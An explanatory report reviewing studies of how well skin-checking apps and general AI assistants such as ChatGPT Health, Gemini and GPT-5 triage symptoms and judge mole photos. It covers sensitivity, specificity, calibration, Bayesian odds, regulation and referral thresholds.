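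The most relevant later study is *Validation of a Market-Approved Artificial Intelligence Mobile Health App* (2022), in which Sangers, Reeder and colleagues tested an app on 785 lesions from 372 patients. The app had a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 70.4%. The researchers deliberately included 367 lesions that had not worried anyone. The app's specificity was 80.1% on these lesions and 45.5% on harmless lesions that had looked suspicious.

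An assistant's specificity is probably higher among real users than in collections of biopsied lesions, for the reasons given in the previous section. The gap that Sangers and colleagues found is direct evidence for this, though it comes from an app and not an assistant. Specificity among real users may still be limited, since the app flagged about one in five lesions that had worried nobody. The app's sensitivity also varied by phone, from 91% on an iPhone to 83% on an Android device, so testing with only one camera can give misleading results.

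### What happened to Dutch users

None of these studies can show whether an app helps its users, because researchers would need to know what people did after they got their rating. In 2019 a large Dutch health insurer offered SkinVision free to 2.2 million adults. In *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection evaluated in a population based setting*, Smak Gregoor and colleagues (2023) used the insurer's claims data to follow those who took up the offer.

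They matched 18,960 people who had completed at least one check with the app to 56,880 similar customers who had not used it, three for each user. They compared the two groups' dermatology claims over the first year. The table converts their percentages to rates per 1,000 people.

| People with a claim for | App users | Matched non-users | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cancer or precancer | 60 | 46 | 14 |
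| A harmless growth or mole | 59 | 17 | 42 |

For each extra person with a cancer or precancer, three extra people had a claim for something harmless. The researchers put the cost at €2,567 per additional cancer or precancer found.

Some of the 14 additional cancers and precancers per 1,000 app users would have been found without the app. People who download a skin-checking app have often just noticed a spot that is growing or bleeding, and many of them would have gone to a doctor anyway. An insurer's records don't show who had noticed a new spot, so matching on those records couldn't correct for this. Some of the 42 harmless lesions would also have turned up without the app, so it isn't clear which way this distorts the ratio of three harmless lesions to each cancer or precancer.

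Comparing everyone who got the offer with a similar group who did not would address this problem. However, under 1% of the 2.2 million people who got the offer completed a check, so even a large effect on users would barely change the average for the whole group.

Even if the app did cause all the extra findings, it is uncertain how much they helped. The count combines precancers with cancers, and most actinic keratoses never turn into anything worse. Some of the cancers may have been overdiagnosed, and others may have been found only a few months sooner. One year of claims can't show whether fewer people developed advanced melanoma, which is the outcome that matters most.

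The study could also detect very little false reassurance. If the app rated a melanoma low-risk and the user stayed at home, a diagnosis two years later would not appear in the first year's claims, so the study would have missed it. The Dutch figures are therefore fairly good evidence that a free app sends more people to dermatologists, and that most of the extra visits are for harmless lesions. They are weaker evidence that it catches more cancers, and almost no evidence of how many it causes people to ignore.

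### From symptom checkers to ChatGPT Health

In an early large test of symptom checkers, *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (*BMJ*, 2015), Semigran and colleagues gave 23 checkers 45 written patient cases. The cases were divided equally between emergencies, problems that needed a doctor but not urgently, and problems that people could treat at home. The checkers listed the right diagnosis first in 34% of attempts and gave the right advice about urgency in 57%. Their urgency advice was right most often for emergencies (80%) and least often for cases suited to home care (33%), because they tended to send people to a doctor unnecessarily.

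In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing it two days later, and report the test in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results or a physical examination. The messages were all text, with no photos.

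The researchers sent each version 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the message included a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms, and whether it mentioned an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance. This made 960 messages. The prompt required ChatGPT Health to answer each one with a short explanation, a confidence figure and one of four letters for urgency, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

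Three doctors had already used published guidelines to decide the right level of urgency for each version. For 30 of the 60 versions, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The table shows the results for the other 30, which had a single right answer.

| Right answer | Replies | Correct | Too relaxed | Too urgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
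| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

When ChatGPT Health made errors, it rated minor problems as too urgent and emergencies as not urgent enough. It sent people with minor problems to a doctor about as often as the symptom checkers of 2015 did, but appeared to handle emergencies much worse.

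### Where the 52% comes from

*Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' own hospital system, Mount Sinai, stated that the tool "under-triaged more than half" of the cases that needed emergency care. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the tool failed to send users to the emergency room in 52% of such cases.

The arithmetic is right, but the 52% represents 33 overly relaxed replies out of 64, and all 64 came from two scenarios. ChatGPT Health gave too relaxed an answer in 28 of 32 replies about a worsening asthma attack and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. All 33 of these replies advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

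One of the journal's reviewers objected to the small number of emergencies, according to the *Peer Review File* (2026) published with the paper. In response, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 replies to these scenarios. Across all six scenarios, it missed the emergency in 33 of 192 replies, or 17%. Neither 52% nor 17% is a good estimate for emergencies in general, because both depend heavily on which emergencies the researchers wrote. The reviewer still thought the asthma result dominated the finding and that more scenarios were needed.

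When ChatGPT Health failed on the asthma case, it sometimes named a warning sign and then dismissed it, for instance because the patient could still speak in full sentences. An assistant could make the same mistake with a mole by noting an uneven border and then reassuring the user because the mole is small. Adding a disclaimer would not help much, and neither would stating a confidence level, since ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong.

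OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for GPs, that it welcomed independent research and continually updates the model, but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. This criticism is partly fair, since ordinary users don't ask for a single-letter answer or forbid the model from asking questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues argued, however, that their messages were complete and well organised, so real conversations would probably go no better.

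Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested this disagreement in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They could not get ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they ran the same 60 cases on six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original prompt, 17% of replies to the four emergency messages (two versions of each of the two scenarios) understated the urgency. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the messages as a patient might and let the models answer freely, but fell to 21% when the models had to answer the rewritten messages with a letter.

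The worse results from free conversation support Ramaswamy and colleagues less than they first appear to, because every free answer scored as too relaxed had told the patient to get seen the same day. The four-level scale has no level for "today", so the scorers put these answers under "24–48 hours". Many free answers also made their advice depend on something the patient should check, which can't be followed up in a test with one message and one reply.

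In a separate set of cases that Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote themselves, the format had the opposite effect. Three models recommended emergency care for asthma in all 25 of their free-text replies, but in at most 6 of 25 when they had to pick a letter. The answer format alone can therefore greatly raise or lower a triage error rate. The same caution applies to any percentage for skin photos, particularly if the scorers have to fit "see someone this week, sooner if it bleeds" into one of four categories.

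### Remarks that play symptoms down

People often mention what others have said about their mole, such as a husband's remark that it has always been there. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that such remarks affected ChatGPT Health's answers only in cases where the doctors had accepted two levels of urgency. In those cases, it departed from its usual answer in 32 of 240 replies with a remark, compared with 8 of 240 without one.

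The friends' remarks shifted ChatGPT Health's advice in both directions. Of the 40 changed answers, 21 were less urgent than usual and 19 were more urgent, which suggests that the remarks did not simply make its advice less urgent. Only 3 of the 480 replies fell below the lowest level of urgency that the doctors accepted. In urgent cases with one right answer, ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough slightly less often with a remark than without one (13.4% against 17.9%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

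The remarks seem to have made borderline answers less stable without making many of them unsafe. But borderline cases are common with skin lesions, and this test had only one skin case.

### The growing mole

That case was a growing mole that might be a melanoma. The doctors decided that the patient should see a doctor in the next few weeks, citing British guidance on suspected cancer and an American checklist of warning signs. ChatGPT Health recommended the same timing in 31 of 32 replies, and the other reply was too urgent. No reply was less urgent than it should have been, even though half of the 32 messages included a remark that played the problem down.

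This result is reassuring, but it is limited evidence. The 32 replies were to two versions of one story with small changes, so they are much closer to two cases than to 32. The right answer was also the level on the scale where ChatGPT Health did best overall. The scale doesn't distinguish a wait of two weeks from one of six, which is a large part of what someone with a suspicious mole needs to know.

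A more serious limitation is that the test included a dangerous mole but no harmless one. An assistant that told everyone with a mole to see a doctor within a few weeks would have scored just as well. ChatGPT Health may come close to doing that, since it sent the person to a doctor in 61 of 64 replies about minor problems described by symptoms alone. The mole case is therefore some evidence of good sensitivity when the description is alarming, but no evidence about specificity.

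### Is reading the image the weak step?

ChatGPT Health was right nearly every time when the message described a growing mole in words. When Bhagwat and colleagues showed ChatGPT photos of 171 cancers, a third of its lists of possible diagnoses contained no cancer. Comparing the mole result with the photo results may not be enough to show that assistants can judge when to refer someone but can't interpret a photo.

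The rule for a changing mole is short and appears in many leaflets, so an assistant could easily have learned it. Interpreting the photo is hard even for doctors. If an assistant mistakes a melanoma for a seborrhoeic keratosis, it can apply the referral rule correctly and still give the wrong advice.

But the two tests differ in more than the use of a photo. The written case stated that the mole was growing, which a single photo can't show, so some of the missed cancers may have looked harmless to any reader. An assistant can often get this missing information by asking a question, whereas a developer could fix the misreading of photos only with a better model. The tests also used different models and asked for different things. ChatGPT Health chose an urgency level, while the assistants in Bhagwat's study listed diagnoses, and an assistant might advise an examination for a lesion that it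 had listed as probably harmless.

Lynch's test comes closer to separating errors in diagnosis from errors in advice, because he asked for both a diagnosis and a decision about follow-up. Both assistants misread the melanoma on the ear as a seborrhoeic keratosis and advised discharge, which is sensible advice for that condition. This fits the idea that the error was in the diagnosis and not in how they chose the follow-up, but it is one case.

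A cleaner comparison would use the same set of lesions, both cancerous and harmless, in every test. Researchers would give an assistant the photo alone, then a dermatologist's written description of it, then the description plus the history, and ask each time how soon the person should see a doctor. If the advice improved a lot with the description, the weak step would be reading the image. If it improved only with the history, the weak step would be giving advice without asking for that history. I expect both effects, so the first conclusion is probably right but incomplete. It also applies mainly to obvious cases, since nobody has shown that assistants apply a sensible rule to a lesion that looks only slightly odd.

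### What the rules cover

Regulators mostly decide whether software is a medical device by its intended purpose, which they judge largely from its maker's claims. An app sold to check moles for cancer generally qualifies. A general assistant that gives the same verdict on the same photo may fall outside the rules if its maker offers it as a general tool. Healthcare Brew notes that OpenAI describes even ChatGPT Health as not "intended for diagnosis or treatment". Ramaswamy and colleagues argued in their replies to reviewers that such products work as triage tools regardless of their disclaimers, because people act on the advice.

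When Freeman and colleagues published their review, European rules put skin apps in class 1, the low-risk group that also includes plasters and reading glasses, according to Physics World's *Smartphone apps fall short on skin cancer diagnosis*. Makers could largely certify these products themselves, and the reviewers concluded that this did not protect the public adequately. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, is stricter. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs a diagnosis in class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. Some apps certified under the old rules can stay on the market until the end of 2028 if their makers meet certain conditions. The EU's AI Act will later add duties for AI devices in the higher classes.

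Great Britain still uses 2002 regulations based on the older European system, so this kind of software can fall into a lower class there than in the EU. The British regulator, the MHRA, has said it intends to raise the classification of such software. It also accepts many devices with European certification.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software that analyses an image to diagnose disease as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, but not software that analyses images or advises patients directly. Physics World reports that the FDA had approved no skin cancer app by 2020. In 2024 the agency authorised DermaSensor, but this is a handheld instrument that helps doctors who are not dermatologists assess lesions, not a phone app for the public.

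The best-known American action against melanoma apps came in February 2015, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, announced cases against the marketers of MelApp and Mole Detective. Users photographed a mole and entered some details, and the app rated the risk of melanoma as low, medium or high. The FTC alleged that the marketers lacked adequate evidence for their claims that the apps could detect melanoma, even at an early stage.

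The company behind MelApp agreed to pay $17,963, and Mole Detective's original marketers agreed to pay $3,930. More importantly, the settlements barred them from claiming that a device could detect melanoma unless they had evidence from human clinical testing. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented, concerned that too strict a standard of evidence could keep useful health apps from consumers.

These cases were about advertising, so the FTC only had to show that the marketers couldn't support their claims, not that either app had missed anyone's melanoma. The same approach would work against a company that advertised its general assistant as a melanoma detector. It is much harder to use against a company that makes no such claim but whose assistant tells a user that a mole looks fine.

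## How to turn a reading of a photo into a probability

An assistant that reads a mole as suspicious still needs to know how common skin cancer is among people like the user. If a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old send photos of brown spots that look the same, the older person's spot is much more likely to be cancer.

The prior probability is the chance of cancer before anyone reads the photo. Nobody seems to have measured it for people who send skin photos to general assistants. In the Dutch insurer's records, 6% of the people who used the skin-checking app had a claim for a cancer or precancer within a year. That figure includes actinic keratoses and covers any lesion on the person, so the chance that one photographed spot is a cancer is probably lower. The examples below mostly assume 1%, a round number, not an estimate.

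### Bayes' rule in odds

Bayes' rule combines the prior probability with the reading of the photo. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds of cancer after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often a reading occurs with cancers, divided by how often it occurs with harmless lesions. For a flag, that is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). For an all-clear, meaning any answer that doesn't flag the lesion, it is (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, while a ratio of 10 turns a 1% chance of cancer into about 9%.

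When Bhagwat and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for three possible diagnoses, its lists had a sensitivity of 81.3% and a specificity of 22.9% for cancer of any kind. The likelihood ratios are:

- flag: 0.813 ÷ 0.771 = about 1.05
- all-clear: 0.187 ÷ 0.229 = about 0.82

If a user has a 1% chance of cancer before Gemini reads the photo, that chance becomes about 1.05% if Gemini flags the lesion and about 0.82% if it doesn't. Among 10,000 such users, 100 of whom have cancer, Gemini would flag 81 of the cancers and about 7,630 of the 9,900 harmless lesions, so 81 of the roughly 7,710 flagged users, or 1.05%, would have cancer.

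Either way, the photo has hardly changed the estimate. Given the size of the test, the true ratio for a flag could plausibly be anywhere from 0.97 to 1.15, so the flags may have carried no information. The all-clears were little more informative. If a person's chance of cancer was already 10% based on their history, an all-clear would lower it only to 8.3%.

The table gives the same calculation for ChatGPT 5.2 and for the three assistants that Andrei and colleagues made choose between benign and malignant.

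| Assistant | Ratio for a flag | Ratio for an all-clear | 1% becomes, after a flag | 1% becomes, after an all-clear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (three diagnoses) | 1.05 | 0.82 | 1.05% | 0.82% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 (three diagnoses) | 1.17 | 0.77 | 1.2% | 0.77% |
| GPT-5 (one verdict) | 2.7 | 0.63 | 2.6% | 0.64% |
| Grok 4 (one verdict) | 2.9 | 0.59 | 2.8% | 0.59% |
| Gemini 3 (one verdict) | 8.0 | 0.55 | 7.5% | 0.56% |

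A flag from Gemini 3 looks much more informative than one from the other models, but its likelihood ratio is based on only three false alarms among 50 harmless lesions, so the true value could plausibly be from about 2.6 to 25.

No all-clear in any row even halves the odds of cancer. For the three assistants that gave a single verdict, easier photos of harmless lesions wouldn't make the all-clears much stronger, because an all-clear is strong evidence only if the assistant rarely misses cancers. Gemini 3 missed 52% of the cancers, so even if it never raised a false alarm, its all-clear would still multiply the odds by 0.52.

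### Ordinary moles and second opinions

These ratios come from collections of biopsied lesions, which contain few plain brown moles, so they may understate how well the assistants do on ordinary photos. If Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its 81.3% sensitivity but cleared 80% of users' harmless lesions, a flag would multiply the odds by about 4 and an all-clear by about 0.23. A flag would then raise a 1% chance to 3.9%, and an all-clear would lower it to 0.24%. The 80% is hypothetical, but the app that Sangers and colleagues tested shows that such a difference between biopsied and ordinary lesions is realistic. At the app's overall sensitivity, a flag multiplied the odds by about 1.6 when the harmless lesions had looked suspicious and by 4.4 when they had worried nobody.

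Specialist classifiers can do better still with better images. The AI systems in the *JAMA Dermatology* comparison with physicians had dermoscopic images. They cleared 94% to 97% of harmless lesions, and their sensitivity and specificity averaged 82%, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. That implies a sensitivity of nearly 70%, so a flag would multiply the odds by more than ten.

All-clears from several assistants can be little more reassuring than one, because the assistants can miss the same cancers. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 all called the same 20 of the 50 cancers benign, and Andrei and colleagues' counts imply that all three also cleared between 31 and 40 of the 50 harmless lesions. Three all-clears together therefore multiply the odds of cancer by between 0.50 and 0.65, about the same as Gemini 3's all-clear alone. If the assistants' errors were unrelated, their likelihood ratios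 would multiply, and the three all-clears would cut the odds to about a fifth.

### Calibration

An assistant could skip this arithmetic and state a probability directly. The number is useful if it is calibrated, which means that it matches how often lesions given that probability turn out to be cancer. If an assistant gives each of 200 lesions a 30% chance of being cancer, about 60 of them should be cancers.

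An assistant can be well calibrated without being able to tell cancers from harmless lesions. About 26% of the lesions in Bhagwat and colleagues' set were cancers, so an assistant that answered "26%" for every photo would have been perfectly calibrated there but useless for telling the lesions apart. Researchers usually measure how well an assistant tells them apart with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher number than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

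A model that is calibrated on a test set will usually stop being calibrated among users, because cancer is rarer among them. To correct for this, its developer can replace the test set's prior odds with the users' prior odds:

corrected odds = stated odds × (users' prior odds ÷ test set's prior odds)

Suppose a model gives a lesion a 30% chance of cancer, and that figure is calibrated for a test set where 26% of lesions are cancers, but only 1% of users' lesions are cancers. The stated odds are 0.43, the test set's prior odds are 0.35 and the users' prior odds are 0.0101. Dividing the stated odds by the test set's prior odds and multiplying by the users' prior odds gives corrected odds of about 0.012, or a probability of 1.2%. The result is close to the 1% prior because the photo was weak evidence, raising the model's estimate only from the 26% it would have given without the photo to 30%.

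| Calibrated probability where 26% of lesions are cancers | Same reading where 5% are | Same reading where 1% are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 18% | 4.1% |
| 90% | 57% | 21% |

The correction is valid when a disease becomes rarer or more common but looks the same as before, as *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains. Skin photos only partly meet this condition, because the harmless lesions that doctors remove look more alarming than the ones most people have. A ragged, nearly black spot should be rarer among users' harmless lesions than among biopsied ones, so the 21% in the last row is probably too low for it. For a plain brown mole, even 0.3% may be too high. The corrected figures are a reasonable starting point, but only testing on users' own photos would show how far off they are.

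Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the problem on 30 medical imaging tasks, none involving skin. They trained a neural network for each task, adjusted its probabilities on one set of images, and then varied how common each diagnosis was in the test images. Calibration error grew as the mix moved further from the original. Temperature scaling, the most popular adjustment, divides all of a model's raw scores by a single number to make it more or less confident overall. It didn't prevent this increase in error. An adjustment that also used an estimate of the new prevalence kept the error close to zero, even when the estimate was slightly wrong.

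Their most extreme mix had ten cases of the most common diagnosis for each case of the rarest. With a 1% prior, harmless lesions outnumber cancers 99 to 1, so an assistant's developer would need to make a larger correction than any tested. Few researchers make any correction, and of 53 papers that had used the same data, only one explicitly mentioned recalibrating its model.

### Stated confidence

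Most studies of general assistants measure confidence by asking the assistant how sure it is, which takes no extra work but gives poor results.

Dolphin and Knowles ran the most relevant test, on photos from the public. They used a larger group of 318 cases and asked each model to rate every diagnosis from one to five, as the dermatologists had done. When Gemini 3 Flash gave a diagnosis the top rating, at least one of three dermatologists had listed the same condition 67% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o-mini. The models' ratings averaged 3.0 to 3.2, and the dermatologists' averaged 2.65.

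Dolphin and Knowles call this overconfidence, which seems right, though a five out of five isn't quite a claim to be correct 100% of the time. Their finding that the models' confidence in their first choice hardly varied from case to case matters more for deciding whom to refer. Each model averaged just over four out of five, with a standard deviation of at most half a point. Confidence was also barely correlated with how difficult the dermatologists had found the case. The correlation was 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A rule such as "refer the user when confidence is low" would therefore pick out few of the cases that dermatologists found hard.

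When Dolphin and Knowles pooled all the diagnoses on the models' lists, higher ratings went with more frequent agreement, probably because the models gave lower ratings to their second and third choices. The ratings seem to reflect how a model ranks the diagnoses much more than how hard the photo is to read.

Probably few of these cases were cancers, because the collection covers all sorts of skin problems. The companies' flagship models might also rate their own answers more accurately than these cheaper ones did.

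Andrei and colleagues tested confidence on cancers directly, by asking GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 how sure they were of each verdict.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of verdicts correct | 65% | 71% | 67% |
| Mean confidence when right | 82.7% | 86.4% | 83.0% |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 75.2% | 84.0% | 75.2% |

Gemini 3's confidence was almost as high when it was wrong as when it was right. It averaged 84.6% on the 26 cancers the model classified as benign, so someone who received one of those answers would have had no hint that it was wrong. GPT-5's and Grok 4's confidence was about eight points lower when they were wrong, which helps a little, but a confidence of 75% would still sound reassuring to many people.

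Andrei and colleagues describe GPT-5 and Grok 4 as better calibrated than Gemini 3, but on average all three assistants overstated their accuracy by a similar amount, about 13 to 15 percentage points. The researchers also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Gemini 3 scored 0.248, and an assistant that answered "50%" every time would have scored 0.25. Gemini 3's confidence therefore cancelled out nearly all the benefit of its more accurate verdicts.

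The test may not reflect ordinary conversations. Several newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused to give a verdict or a number. The other three answered a prompt that described the task as a computing experiment and forbade hedging, and that wording could easily have changed the confidence figures.

Calibration also depends heavily on the mix of lesions, as Gemini 3's results show. Being 85% sure that a lesion is benign implies a 15% chance of cancer. That was far too low in this test, where 26 of the 73 lesions that Gemini 3 classified as benign (36%) were cancers. Among users with a 1% prior, the same classification would leave about a 0.6% chance of cancer, so 15% would be far too high.

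### Other ways to measure uncertainty

Developers can measure a model's uncertainty without asking the model to state it. One way is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) points out that this works without access to the model's internal probabilities, so outside researchers can do it too.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on X-rays and other scans, asking each question 20 times and using the agreement between answers as a measure of confidence. Agreement was better calibrated than the models' stated confidence, but it was still much too high. The largest model in one family averaged 95% agreement and was right 65% of the time. Larger models weren't reliably better calibrated than smaller ones.

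Asking a model the same question several times can't reveal an error it makes every time. *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, a study of gum disease, tested Claude by having it stage each case in three separate sessions. Claude gave the wrong stage in 7 of the 12 cases where its answers split two to one, and in only 7 of the 92 where all three agreed. A split was a good warning sign, but about half the errors occurred in cases where all three answers agreed.

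No study of skin photos appears to have tested whether inconsistent answers predict missed cancers. The German and Swiss team found that assistants' verdicts on skin images sometimes change between attempts, so there is at least some variation to measure. The 20 cancers that three assistants all called benign are a reason for caution, because each assistant might well repeat that error on every attempt.

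Another way is to use token probabilities. A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picking one. If the question is "Is this a melanoma?", a developer can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" before the model picks either. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Google's open medical model MedGemma. On two collections of skin images, the token probabilities had average AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.65. When the model wrote a probability out as text, the figures were 0.55 and 0.54, only slightly better than guessing, so the written numbers left out some of the model's information about the lesions.

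An AUROC of 0.70 is still weak. These figures are also averages over several diagnoses, so they don't show how well the scores separate cancers from harmless lesions. Gemma 3, MedGemma's general-purpose counterpart, did slightly better on both collections (0.75 and 0.68), even though MedGemma's training included skin images.

Token probabilities also let a developer adjust the threshold for flagging an image. In the same study, MedGemma answered "no" for every chest X-ray when asked whether the image was normal. After Wienholt and colleagues lowered the threshold for "yes" from 0.5 to 0.005, it answered "yes" for 94.5% of the normal images and still answered "no" for 69.6% of the abnormal ones. An assistant that calls nearly every mole benign may likewise be ranking moles by risk fairly well but using a poor threshold.

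Irrelevant details in a photo can also affect these probabilities. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that OpenFlamingo-4B, a small open model, gave "malignant" a lower probability when the lesion appeared on a face or neck than on plain skin. Basal cell carcinomas usually grow on the face or neck, so a lower probability there is hard to justify.

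### Recalibration and lists of diagnoses

A developer can recalibrate a probability from any source on cases that the model hasn't seen. If 60% of lesions rated 85% are cancers, the developer reports 60% instead. Byun and colleagues found that recalibration worked much better than rewording the prompt. For their mid-sized models, recalibration cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 24 percentage points to 4 on questions with fixed answers, and from 42 to 4 on open ones.

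Recalibration of this kind changes the numbers but not their order. If a model gives a harmless mole a higher number than a melanoma, it will still do so afterwards, so AUROC stays the same. If the original numbers carry no information, the best recalibration can do is replace them all with the average rate of cancer. To improve the order, a developer has to add new information. Byun and colleagues raised AUROC by about five points on average by including a measure of whether each answer was based on the image.

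In dermatology, most work on recalibration involves specialist classifiers. *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026) reports low calibration error for several types of lesion after temperature scaling. In *SkinCLIP-VL*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built calibration into training and roughly halved a skin model's calibration error. Neither result shows that the probabilities would stay calibrated among phone users with a different mix of lesions.

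Conformal prediction replaces the single number with a list of diagnoses and a guarantee about how often the list contains the right one. In its simplest form, a developer runs the model on photos with known diagnoses and finds a cut-off low enough that the true diagnosis scores above it in, say, 90% of them. For each new photo, the model lists every diagnosis that scores above the cut-off. An easy photo might produce only "mole", and a hard one "mole, melanoma, seborrhoeic keratosis". This is more informative than always asking for three diagnoses, because the length of the list shows how uncertain the model is.

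The length of the list of diagnoses varies a good deal between image collections. In *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (2025), with an 80% guarantee, most lists for images from the ISIC archive had one or two diagnoses, but most lists for a second collection had several.

Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found more serious problems. They tested the method on a standard set of skin images with seven possible diagnoses. The lists contained the right diagnosis as often as guaranteed overall, but more often than guaranteed for moles and less often for melanomas. The guarantee is an average over all lesions, so good results on the many moles made up for bad ones on the melanomas. When they grouped the diagnoses into benign and malignant and required a high guarantee,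 most lists contained both, which would not help anyone decide whether to see a doctor.

The guarantee also depends on new photos resembling the ones used to set the cut-off. In a separate test on images of tissue samples, the guarantee failed when the researchers changed either the clinic or the mix of diagnoses. A cut-off set on biopsied lesions would therefore probably fail on users' photos, for the same reason that a calibrated 30% does.

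### Checking calibration by skin tone and lesion type

A model can be well calibrated on average and badly wrong for a particular group. In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 lesions a 10% chance of cancer, and 100 of them are cancers. Of these lesions, 900 are on light skin and include 70 cancers, a rate of about 8%. The other 100 are on dark skin and include 30 cancers, a rate of 30%. The model looks well calibrated overall, but its estimate for lesions on dark skin is a third of the true rate.

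The danger is realistic because Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 were both much worse at naming cancers on dark skin. If they also flag fewer of those cancers, an all-clear on dark skin is weaker evidence than the overall ratio suggests. The prior probability is also different, because skin cancer is much less common in people with dark skin. Bhagwat and colleagues' photos don't reflect this difference. About 23% of the lesions were cancers in the darkest group and about 24% in the lightest, so a single correction for prevalence would be wrong for at least one of the groups.

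Very few datasets contain enough cancers on dark skin to test calibration there. *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking for Skin Cancer* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) examined the classifier that won a large melanoma competition in 2020. One of the paper's two datasets recorded skin type. Of its 603 lesions, 22 were on type IV skin, including three melanomas, and none were on type V or VI, so the paper could not usefully test calibration for dark skin.

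They did find miscalibration on the competition's own images, where the classifier was more prone to overestimating the risk of melanoma than to underestimating it. Age was the patient characteristic most closely linked to the errors. Their test counted any departure from perfect calibration, however small, so it doesn't show that the errors were large enough to change anyone's advice. But an assistant can easily ask for someone's age, and developers can check calibration by age with the data they already have.

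*Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) describes a method for conformal lists that narrowed the differences between skin types on a collection covering 114 skin conditions. The method doesn't use skin-type labels, but the researchers still needed them to check whether it had worked.

Each lesion type needs its own calibration check because some errors are much more harmful than others. A model that overstates the risk of seborrhoeic keratoses and understates the risk of thin melanomas could look well calibrated overall. Performance also depends on which similar-looking lesions the model has to tell apart. *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatopathology*, a review, reports that GPT-4o caught most melanomas when the alternative was a mole, but that both GPT-4o and Gemini could miss squamous cell carcinomas when the alternative was an actinic keratosis.

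Types of lesion that were absent from a model's training data are harder still. In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models*, 25 leading specialist classifiers labelled 47% of the images of such lesions as malignant. A high probability of melanoma may therefore only mean that the classifier wasn't trained on the true diagnosis.

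## When to advise seeing a doctor, and how soon

Whether someone should show a doctor a mole that has a 2% chance of being cancer depends on how much a visit would help if the mole is cancer, and how much of a burden the visit would be if it's harmless.

### The referral threshold

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how to combine these in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They were asking when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, but the same reasoning applies to advising a medical examination. Let p be the chance of cancer, B the benefit of an examination to someone who has cancer, and H the harm of an examination to someone who doesn't. Advising the examination does more good than harm when

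p × B > (1 − p) × H

The two sides are equal at the referral threshold, p*:

p* = H ÷ (H + B)

Only the ratio of B to H matters, so nobody has to measure either in absolute terms.

| B ÷ H | Referral threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 32 | 1 in 33, or about 3% |
| 50 | 1 in 51, or about 2% |
| 200 | 1 in 201, or about 0.5% |

Someone who sets the threshold at 3% is therefore willing to accept 32 unneeded examinations for one needed one.

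*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines the benefit of treatment, B, as the difference in outcome between treating and not treating a patient who has the disease. For someone with a suspicious mole, the alternative to seeing a doctor now is usually seeing one later, so B is the harm avoided by going now, which is much less than the whole value of curing a melanoma.

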